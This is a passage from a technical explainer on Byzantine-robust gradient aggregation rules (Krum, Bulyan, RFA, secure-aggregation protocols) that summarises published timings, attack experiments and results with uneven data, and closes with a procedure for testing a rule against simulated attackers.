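El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed the rules alone on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, using 7 to 39 random gradients with 100,000 to ten million coordinates. The times for Multi-Krum and Multi-Bulyan grew quadratically with the number of gradients, as expected. With ten million coordinates, Multi-Krum was still faster than PyTorch's coordinate-wise median for up to 17 workers. With 100,000 coordinates, it was faster only with seven workers. Graphics cards are well suited to computing distances because they can compute many in parallel. The times exclude the transfer of gradients to the card's memory.

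Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, give more recent timings for ten clients per round and a network of about 10,000 parameters, with aggregation on an ordinary processor:

| Rule | Mean time per round |
|---|---|
| Krum | 7.1 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 8.2 ms |
| Coordinate-wise median | 29 ms |
| Geometric median | 76 ms |
| Bulyan | 402 ms |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 406 ms |
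| SpectralKrum | 1,312 ms |

Computing Krum's distances takes only 1.35 million operations here, so most of its 7 milliseconds is probably overhead. The trimmed mean takes 14 times as long as the median, although both can be computed by sorting the values in each coordinate. Differences this large come more from the code than from the rules, and they are a poor guide to running times for a model with a billion parameters.

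SpectralKrum, which the paper introduces, runs Krum on only 50 numbers per client, but it is still the slowest rule because it first has to find the 50 directions that best describe past updates. Compressing the gradients saves time only if the compression is fast.

### Rules that work on hidden gradients

Secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to hide clients' individual updates in federated learning and reveal only a sum or an average. In one common design, clients add random numbers to their updates, and the random numbers cancel in the total.

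RFA, the geometric-median method of Pillutla and colleagues, runs an existing protocol of this kind once per Weiszfeld step, so the operator doesn't have to develop a new one. Three steps take three times the communication of an ordinary round and give the server three differently weighted averages instead of one.

RFA assumes that clients follow the averaging protocol, and Pillutla and colleagues say that any method built only from secure averages must assume this too. Otherwise, a Byzantine client could submit a false value to every average, and the server could not inspect it. They suggest that secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that run code the device's owner can't alter, could prevent this.

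Krum-type rules need a protocol that reveals the pairwise distances and nothing else about the individual updates. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, construct one for Multi-Krum:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and divides it into K pieces. It uses the pieces as coefficients of a polynomial, adds random terms, and sends every other client the polynomial's value at a different point. A limited number of colluding clients can learn nothing from these values.
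2. Each client does the same with a second polynomial that has the pieces in reverse order.
3. For every pair of updates, each client multiplies the differences between the values it has received and sends the server the result, with further random terms added.
4. The server combines these results into a polynomial, in which one coefficient is the squared distance between the two updates. Error-correcting codes allow it to do this even if some clients send false results.
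5. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces the selected clients. Every client adds up the values it holds from them, and the server reconstructs the sum of their updates.

Reversing the order produces the distance. Suppose K = 2 and the difference between two updates is split into halves a and b. Without the random terms, the polynomials are a + bx and b + ax. The coefficient of x in their product is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which is the squared distance. The protocol places the random terms at higher powers of x, so they do not affect this coefficient.

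Clients also have to publish commitments, short cryptographic values that prevent them from sending inconsistent data later.

Protecting privacy requires clients to send more data and do more computation. Consider a system with 1,000 clients and a model of 21.8 million parameters, with up to 100 Byzantine clients, 100 colluding ones and 200 that drop out. According to the formulas of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, each client sends about 220 million numbers, ten times as many as without protection. An earlier protocol, BREA, requires 21.8 billion per client. These figures cover only communication, and the commitments also add a cryptographic operation for every coordinate.

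*PRoVeFL* (2026) tested private aggregation with 10 to 200 clients and several servers. The computation needed for Krum and the trimmed mean grew quadratically with the number of clients, while the computation needed to check only the length of each update grew linearly. A length check therefore needs much less computation for a large group, but it cannot detect a harmful update of normal length.

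The distances alone show how all the updates lie relative to one another, so the server can see which clients have similar updates and may infer that they hold similar data. Privacy also depends on m, the number of selected gradients. Krum uses m = 1, so the sum that the server reconstructs is one client's complete update. Such a protocol can therefore hide individual updates only if it uses Multi-Krum with a larger m.

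## Testing the rule under attack and with uneven data

A training run can meet the conditions of the proofs and still produce a poor model. Distance-based rules such as Krum have two main weaknesses. An attacker can hide a large error in a few coordinates, and the rule can reject gradients from honest workers whose data differs from the majority's.

### How a large error can hide among many coordinates

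A distance over all d coordinates can hide a large error in one of them, a weakness that Bulyan addresses. To see how large, suppose that honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Two of them then lie about σ√(2d) apart, because their squared distance is about 2dσ². For a model with a million parameters that is about 1,400σ, although they typically differ by only about σ in any one coordinate.

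This leaves room for a harmful vector. It can be wrong by about σ√d in one coordinate, here 1,000σ, and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another, as long as it is close to them in all other coordinates. In the Bulyan paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the possible error also grows with the number of attackers, because colluding vectors lower one another's Krum scores. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate limits the error in a single coordinate, but a vector can still be wrong by nearly that limit in every coordinate.

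This is consistent with Krum's guarantees, which limit the error of the whole vector. An error of σ√d is as long as the noise in any single honest gradient, but an attacker can concentrate it in one parameter and push that parameter the same way every round. Honest noise changes direction from round to round, so with a constant learning rate, T rounds of it typically move a parameter in proportion to σ√T. In a model with 80,000 parameters, one harmful round can therefore move a parameter as far as honest noise typically would in 80,000 rounds. Training may then settle in a region where the gradient is small but the model is useless.

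El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on a network of about 80,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of about a million that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used as many attackers as Krum's condition allows, 27 of 57 workers for the digits and 18 of 39 for the photographs. On the digits, the attack lasted 50 training steps, and neither Krum nor the medoid recovered in the next 950. On the photographs, the attack never stopped. After 1,000 steps, Krum's accuracy was 33 percent lower and the medoid had produced no useful model.

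The rule that averages the tightest group of n − f vectors kept its accuracy on the photographs, but the comparison is not quite fair. Its slow subset search limited it to 11 workers, and it had larger batches.

Bulyan was tested with nine attackers among 39 workers, the most it can tolerate. With a high learning rate on the digits, Krum and the medoid failed again, while Bulyan performed as well as averaging only the honest gradients. With a learning rate one fifth as high, Krum and the medoid still learned, but slowly. On the photographs, the attack affected Krum and the medoid but not Bulyan. Without attackers, Bulyan learned almost as fast as averaging once batches reached 24 digits or 36 photographs.

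Bulyan reduces how far an attacker can shift each coordinate of the aggregated gradient from about σ√d to about σ, where σ is the noise in one coordinate and d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. The figures in the Bulyan paper's abstract, at least √d before and 1/√d after, differ by a factor of d because they use different units. The first is a multiple of the noise in one coordinate, and the second is a multiple of the noise in a whole gradient, which is √d times as large.

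Bulyan limits each coordinate to roughly the spread of the honest gradients, but small errors can still add up across coordinates. If each of the d coordinates is wrong by σ, the whole vector is wrong by σ√d. The "A Little Is Enough" attack exploits this by staying within the honest spread in every coordinate.

### When workers hold different data

Krum can also fail without any attacker. Suppose 12 of 20 phones hold English text and eight hold Spanish, and language accounts for most of the difference between their gradients. With f = 6, each Krum score covers 12 neighbours. An English phone has 11 English neighbours and one Spanish one, while a Spanish phone has seven Spanish neighbours and five English ones. Krum therefore selects an English phone in every round, and the eight Spanish phones have no influence on the model. As in the earlier example of 11 zeros and nine ones, lowering f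 does not help.

In training, this appears as poor accuracy on the minority's data while the majority's loss keeps falling. If the rule favors different groups in different rounds, accuracy can fluctuate instead.

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured the effect with 20 clients. They split the data either evenly or by a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to simulate uneven data. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the split more uneven, and their value of 0.1 left every client without some classes. In each round, clients sent either one gradient, for 6,000 rounds, or the result of 50 local training steps, for 600 rounds. The table gives accuracy without any attack; random guessing would give about 10 percent.

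| Task | Client's work per round | Data | Average | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One gradient | Even | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Digits | One gradient | Uneven | 96.7% | 78.6% | 57.6% |
| Digits | 50 steps | Even | 98.1% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Digits | 50 steps | Uneven | 96.9% | 73.1% | 46.6% |
| Photographs | One gradient | Even | 82.4% | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Photographs | One gradient | Uneven | 81.2% | 10.0% | 17.1% |
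| Photographs | 50 steps | Even | 80.2% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Photographs | 50 steps | Uneven | 63.4% | 27.1% | 28.0% |

The figures for the geometric median are suspiciously close to Krum's. With even data and no attack, the geometric median should behave much like an average, as Xie and colleagues observed in 2018. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to such rules tending to select a single update, which is true of the medoid but not of the geometric median. Their program may have stopped close to one of the received vectors, so these results are weak evidence against the geometric median.

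With five Byzantine clients, the result depended heavily on the attack. These are the accuracies for photographs with even data and one gradient per round:

| Effect of the attack | Average | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise | 10.0% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| Reverses the attackers' own gradients | 57.6% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| Trains attackers on wrong labels | 75.9% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
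| Pulls weakly against the honest average | 81.2% | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| Pulls strongly against the honest average | 10.0% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| Shifts coordinates within the honest spread | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.2% |

Krum protects against vectors that would ruin an average, but it does worse than averaging against the weak pull and the wrong labels. A Little Is Enough, an attack that stays within the spread of the honest gradients, defeats both Krum and averaging. Larger batches made the rules more resistant to this attack, as expected, since they reduce the noise that conceals it.

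With uneven data, the same attack sometimes made Krum more accurate. On the digits with one gradient per round, Krum reached 93.8 percent accuracy under attack and 78.6 percent without it, so an operator who tested only under this attack would badly misjudge the rule. Krum probably did better under attack because the attackers' vectors were close to the honest average, which made selecting one of them better than selecting any single honest client's gradient.

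The attack may have been too weak for such data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that older attacks become much more effective when adjusted to the wider spread of gradients from uneven data, and often do more harm than attacks designed for such data. Earlier experiments may therefore have overstated how well defences work when data is uneven.

Uneven data also make each additional attacker more harmful. The limit f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²), where B² measures how fast the workers' differences grow with the gradient, first appeared in work by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They showed that B² matters even in simple regression. If one worker's gradient equals the parameter θ and another's is always zero, their variance is θ²/4, which no fixed limit ζ² can cover. Below the limit on f/n, the excess loss that no algorithm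 can avoid is at least proportional to

ζ² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

With n = 20 and B² = 1, the fraction is 0.14 for f = 2, 0.5 for f = 4 and 3 for f = 6. A successful test with four attackers is therefore little evidence of how the rule will perform with six.

### Momentum at the workers

One way to reduce the attackers' room is to make the honest vectors less noisy. With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

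Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ,

where Gₜ is its new gradient and β is between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from round to round, this multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 that is 1/19, the same reduction as from batches 19 times larger, at almost no extra cost. The averaging has to take place before aggregation, because Krum compares the vectors it receives.

Momentum also removes the noise floor that limits the 2017 guarantee near a minimum. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved a bound for a model drawn at random from those visited in training. If the rule has robustness coefficient κ, the expected squared gradient after T rounds is at most 36κζ² plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. When all workers hold the same data, ζ² is zero, so the bound approaches zero as T grows. Longer runs need a smaller learning rate and a β closer to 1.

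The 36κζ² term remains because a worker's momentum still reflects only that worker's data. Too much averaging also makes the vectors out of date. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) varied the weight of the newest gradient, 1 − β, while training on photographs under attack. Accuracy was 73.4 percent without momentum, 82.7 percent with a weight of 0.3, 74.0 percent with 0.1 and 51.0 percent with 0.03.

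### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing for uneven data. In every round, the server shuffles the vectors into small groups and applies the robust rule to the groups' averages, which resembles the median of batch averages described earlier. In their example where half the workers hold +1 and half hold −1, about half of all random pairs average to 0, the true mean. Krum can then select 0, although no worker sent it.

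As with those batches, each Byzantine worker can spoil a whole bucket, so four attackers among 20 workers can spoil four of the ten pairs. Krum's 2017 condition requires at least 11 vectors to withstand four attackers, so pairing workers lowers the largest permitted f from eight to three. Larger buckets lower it further.

The result also depends on the random shuffle, which may put several attackers in the same bucket or, less favorably, spread them over many. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness weakens the worst-case guarantee and remains even when workers compute exact gradients.

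### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, instead of averaging random groups. The server then applies the robust rule to these averages. Any two sets of n − f vectors share at least n − 2f members, so the averages lie much closer together than the original vectors, and each reflects the data of many workers.

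In the seven-worker example with attackers at −10 and −110, mixing changes every honest value to 10, the honest mean, and Krum returns it. When both attackers send 5, mixing raises the original Krum's output only from 5 to 6.8, because the attackers' value still counts three times in its own neighbourhood.

If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

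8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

For Krum, with their bound κ ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), this gives:

| n | f | Bound for Krum | Bound for Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.06 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.33 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| 17 | 4 | 8.67 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 10.5 | 39.4 |

The proved gain therefore depends on the share of Byzantine workers. It disappears when that share reaches just under 10 percent, and above that plain Krum has the smaller bound. Multi-Krum with m = n − f also averages n − f vectors. For 100 workers, its bound from the earlier section is lower in both extreme cases, at 0.064 for f = 1 and 0.90 for f = 10.

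Mixing performs much better in experiments than the bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. All workers used momentum with β = 0.9. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0 percent accuracy. The table shows the highest accuracy during 800 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Shifts within the honest spread | Pull against the honest average | Wrong labels | Reversed gradients | Copying an honest worker |
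|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.3% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 86.8% |
| Krum with bucketing | 44.8% | 36.1% | 56.2% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Krum with mixing | 78.3% | 70.1% | 93.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 57.9% | 96.9% |
| Geometric median with bucketing | 39.8% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Geometric median with mixing | 81.3% | 75.3% | 94.2% | 86.3% | 97.2% |

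With 17 workers and f = 4, mixing makes the proved bound almost three times worse but raises Krum's lowest accuracy from 10 to 70 percent. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of vectors, which these attacks evidently did not produce. Momentum alone was not enough to fix Krum's poor performance. The geometric median depended less on mixing, and it did better without it against attacks that shift vectors within the spread of the honest ones.

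The highest accuracy in a run can overstate performance because it doesn't show any later collapse. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for Krum with bucketing against wrong labels.

Mixing need not take much longer than Krum alone. The server can calculate the distances between mixed vectors from the original pairwise distances, so the only mixed vector it has to compute in full is the one Krum selects.

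### Applying Krum to one layer at a time

As another repair, *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* applies Krum separately to each layer of a network and joins the selected pieces. One of the networks in its experiments has a layer with 1.6 million parameters and another with about 600. When Krum is applied to the whole gradient, the large layer almost entirely determines the distances, so the small one has almost no effect on which gradient is selected.

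Layerwise selection also limits the √d weakness. The large layer's noise no longer masks an error in the small layer, so the largest error that can pass selection there falls from about 1,260 times the noise of one coordinate to about 24 times. In the large layer, this limit barely changes.

The paper proves that the layerwise rule keeps Krum's 2017 guarantee if the guarantee holds in every layer. It also argues that having fewer coordinates per layer improves the angle α, but this does not follow, because each layer's part of the true gradient is shorter too, and the worst layer's ratio of noise to gradient can't be lower than the ratio for the whole vector. However, adding up the layers' bounds, instead of using only the worst angle, shows that the expected output is at least as well aligned with the true gradient as the whole-vector bound guarantees.

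The full method also shortens updates longer than the median to the median length, and compares updates by cosine distance, which depends only on direction, instead of ordinary distance. The paper treats the two distances as equivalent after this step, but that would be true only if all updates had the same length, and the shorter half keep their original lengths.

Each client trained for ten passes over its data per round. Without attackers, the average accuracy over the last ten rounds was:

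| Task | Krum | Layerwise | Cosine | Layerwise and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, even data | 84.4% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| Digits, one writer per client | 89.9% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Smiling faces, one person per client | 72.4% | 71.2% | 87.0% | 88.5% |

Layerwise selection alone did not help with the face data, possibly because it can combine layers from clients that trained on different people's faces. Those layers may not work well together.

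The only attack in the paper gives some of the attackers' training examples random labels. It barely affected ordinary Krum, whose accuracy on the faces fell from 72.4 to 72.3 percent. The experiments show that the method can make Krum more accurate, but they hardly test its resistance to attack. The paper's "Bulyan" is Multi-Krum with m = 5, without Bulyan's second stage. On the photographs, cosine distance raised this version's accuracy from 82.8 to 94.6 percent, while layerwise selection alone made no difference.

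### The 2026 study of Muon

Most of these experiments use older optimisers. Malinovsky and colleagues combined robust aggregation with Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Workers send their momentum to the server, which aggregates it using RFA, the smoothed geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues. Muon then turns the result into a step.

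In the main tests, 25 workers trained two image models on CIFAR-10, split among them with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The models were ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, and a small vision transformer, with 5.4 million. Attacked runs had five Byzantine workers, and the server applied RFA to buckets of two. Under the most damaging attack, ResNet-18 reached 74.0 percent accuracy with Muon and 41.3 percent with the next best optimiser. The transformer reached 47.1 and 35.0 percent, respectively.

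These results concern the optimiser, since the aggregation rule was the same throughout. When Malinovsky and colleagues varied the rule, plain averaging did at least as well as RFA in all 12 combinations of optimiser and condition that they compared. Two of the attacks only shortened the average, to about 60 and 78 percent of the length it would have if all workers were honest, and Muon's step does not depend on that length. Such attacks are too weak to test whether a robust rule is necessary.

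A stronger attack gave a different result. In each round, the attackers tested four harmful messages against the server's RFA rule and sent the most damaging one. The same 20 honest workers took part in every run.

| Rule, with Muon and buckets of two | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 88.7% | 10.0% |
| RFA | 88.1% | 36.5% |

RFA kept more accuracy even though the attackers had chosen their messages to harm it. It still lost more than half its accuracy, and a search through more than four messages could have found a more damaging one.

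The study also tested bucketing and mixing under three of the milder attacks. Without mixing, RFA improved as buckets grew from one worker to two and then four. Mixing made RFA worse against reversed updates at every bucket size. Against the other two attacks, it helped RFA without buckets but lowered accuracy by two to three points with buckets of four. No combination reached the accuracy of plain averaging.

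Large buckets bring the rule closer to plain averaging, which happened to do best against these attacks, so the results don't show that large buckets are safer. With 25 workers in buckets of four, five attackers can spoil five of the seven buckets. The tests with eight attackers have a similar problem, because the attackers can spoil eight of 13 pairs. In those tests, Muon reached 69.1 percent with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, 86.9 percent with 1 and 90.1 percent with 10.

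Overall accuracy also did not show the large differences between classes. Under the most damaging attack in the main tests, ResNet-18 with Muon reached 74.0 percent accuracy overall but only 25.1 percent on its worst class. Without attackers, accuracy on the worst class was 72.4 percent.

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short children's stories, using nine workers, seven of them honest. They measured perplexity per byte, where lower values mean better predictions and 1 is perfect. With RFA and no attack, perplexity was 1.875 for Muon and 2.268 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. Under the attack that harmed them most, these rose to 1.938 and 2.358. The language tests did not include plain averaging, so they don't show how much of this stability came from RFA.

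### A test procedure

An operator can test an aggregation rule before relying on it by simulating attackers. The simulation should use the real model or one of similar size, because a smaller model's gradient has fewer coordinates for an attacker to manipulate.

1. **Measure the cost without attackers.** Train once with plain averaging and once with the robust rule, using the intended f and the same number of rounds. Tune the learning rate separately for each. If the robust rule is already much less accurate, attacks are not the main problem.

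2. **Keep the honest workers the same.** Use the same honest workers and data in every run, and add the attackers to them. In the run without an attack, the additional workers can send the honest average, as in the later controls by Malinovsky and colleagues. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy may come from having fewer honest workers.

3. **Use several kinds of attack.** Include remote vectors, small shifts in all coordinates, large errors in a few coordinates, copies of an honest worker's vector, and training on wrong labels. Adjust their strength to the spread of the honest gradients, and let at least one attack take the server's rule into account. Run plain averaging against each attack too. If averaging survives, the attack says little about whether the robust rule is needed.

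4. **Make the data uneven.** Use the workers' real division of data if possible. Otherwise, repeat the tests with Dirichlet parameters such as 10, 1 and 0.1. Record accuracy for each class or group of workers, because an average can hide a group that the rule ignores.

5. **Vary f and the number of attackers separately.** For 20 workers, test f = 2, 4 and 6 with zero, two, four and six attackers. This shows both the accuracy lost to an unnecessarily high f and the damage when f is too low. For Multi-Krum, change m along with f, and with bucketing, check that enough buckets remain.

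6. **Repeat the runs and compare the worst results.** Use at least five random seeds and report the accuracy of the final model. The best model along the way is a fair measure only if the server has separate trusted data with which to find it. Then compare rules by their lowest accuracy across the attacks, since a real attacker can choose the one that works best.

Testing one rule with three levels of data unevenness, five attacks, three values of f, three non-zero attacker counts and five seeds takes 675 attacked runs. An operator can save time by running every combination once and then repeating those with the lowest accuracy. A small model can help find mistakes in the code, but the final tests of errors in a few coordinates need a model with the full number of parameters.
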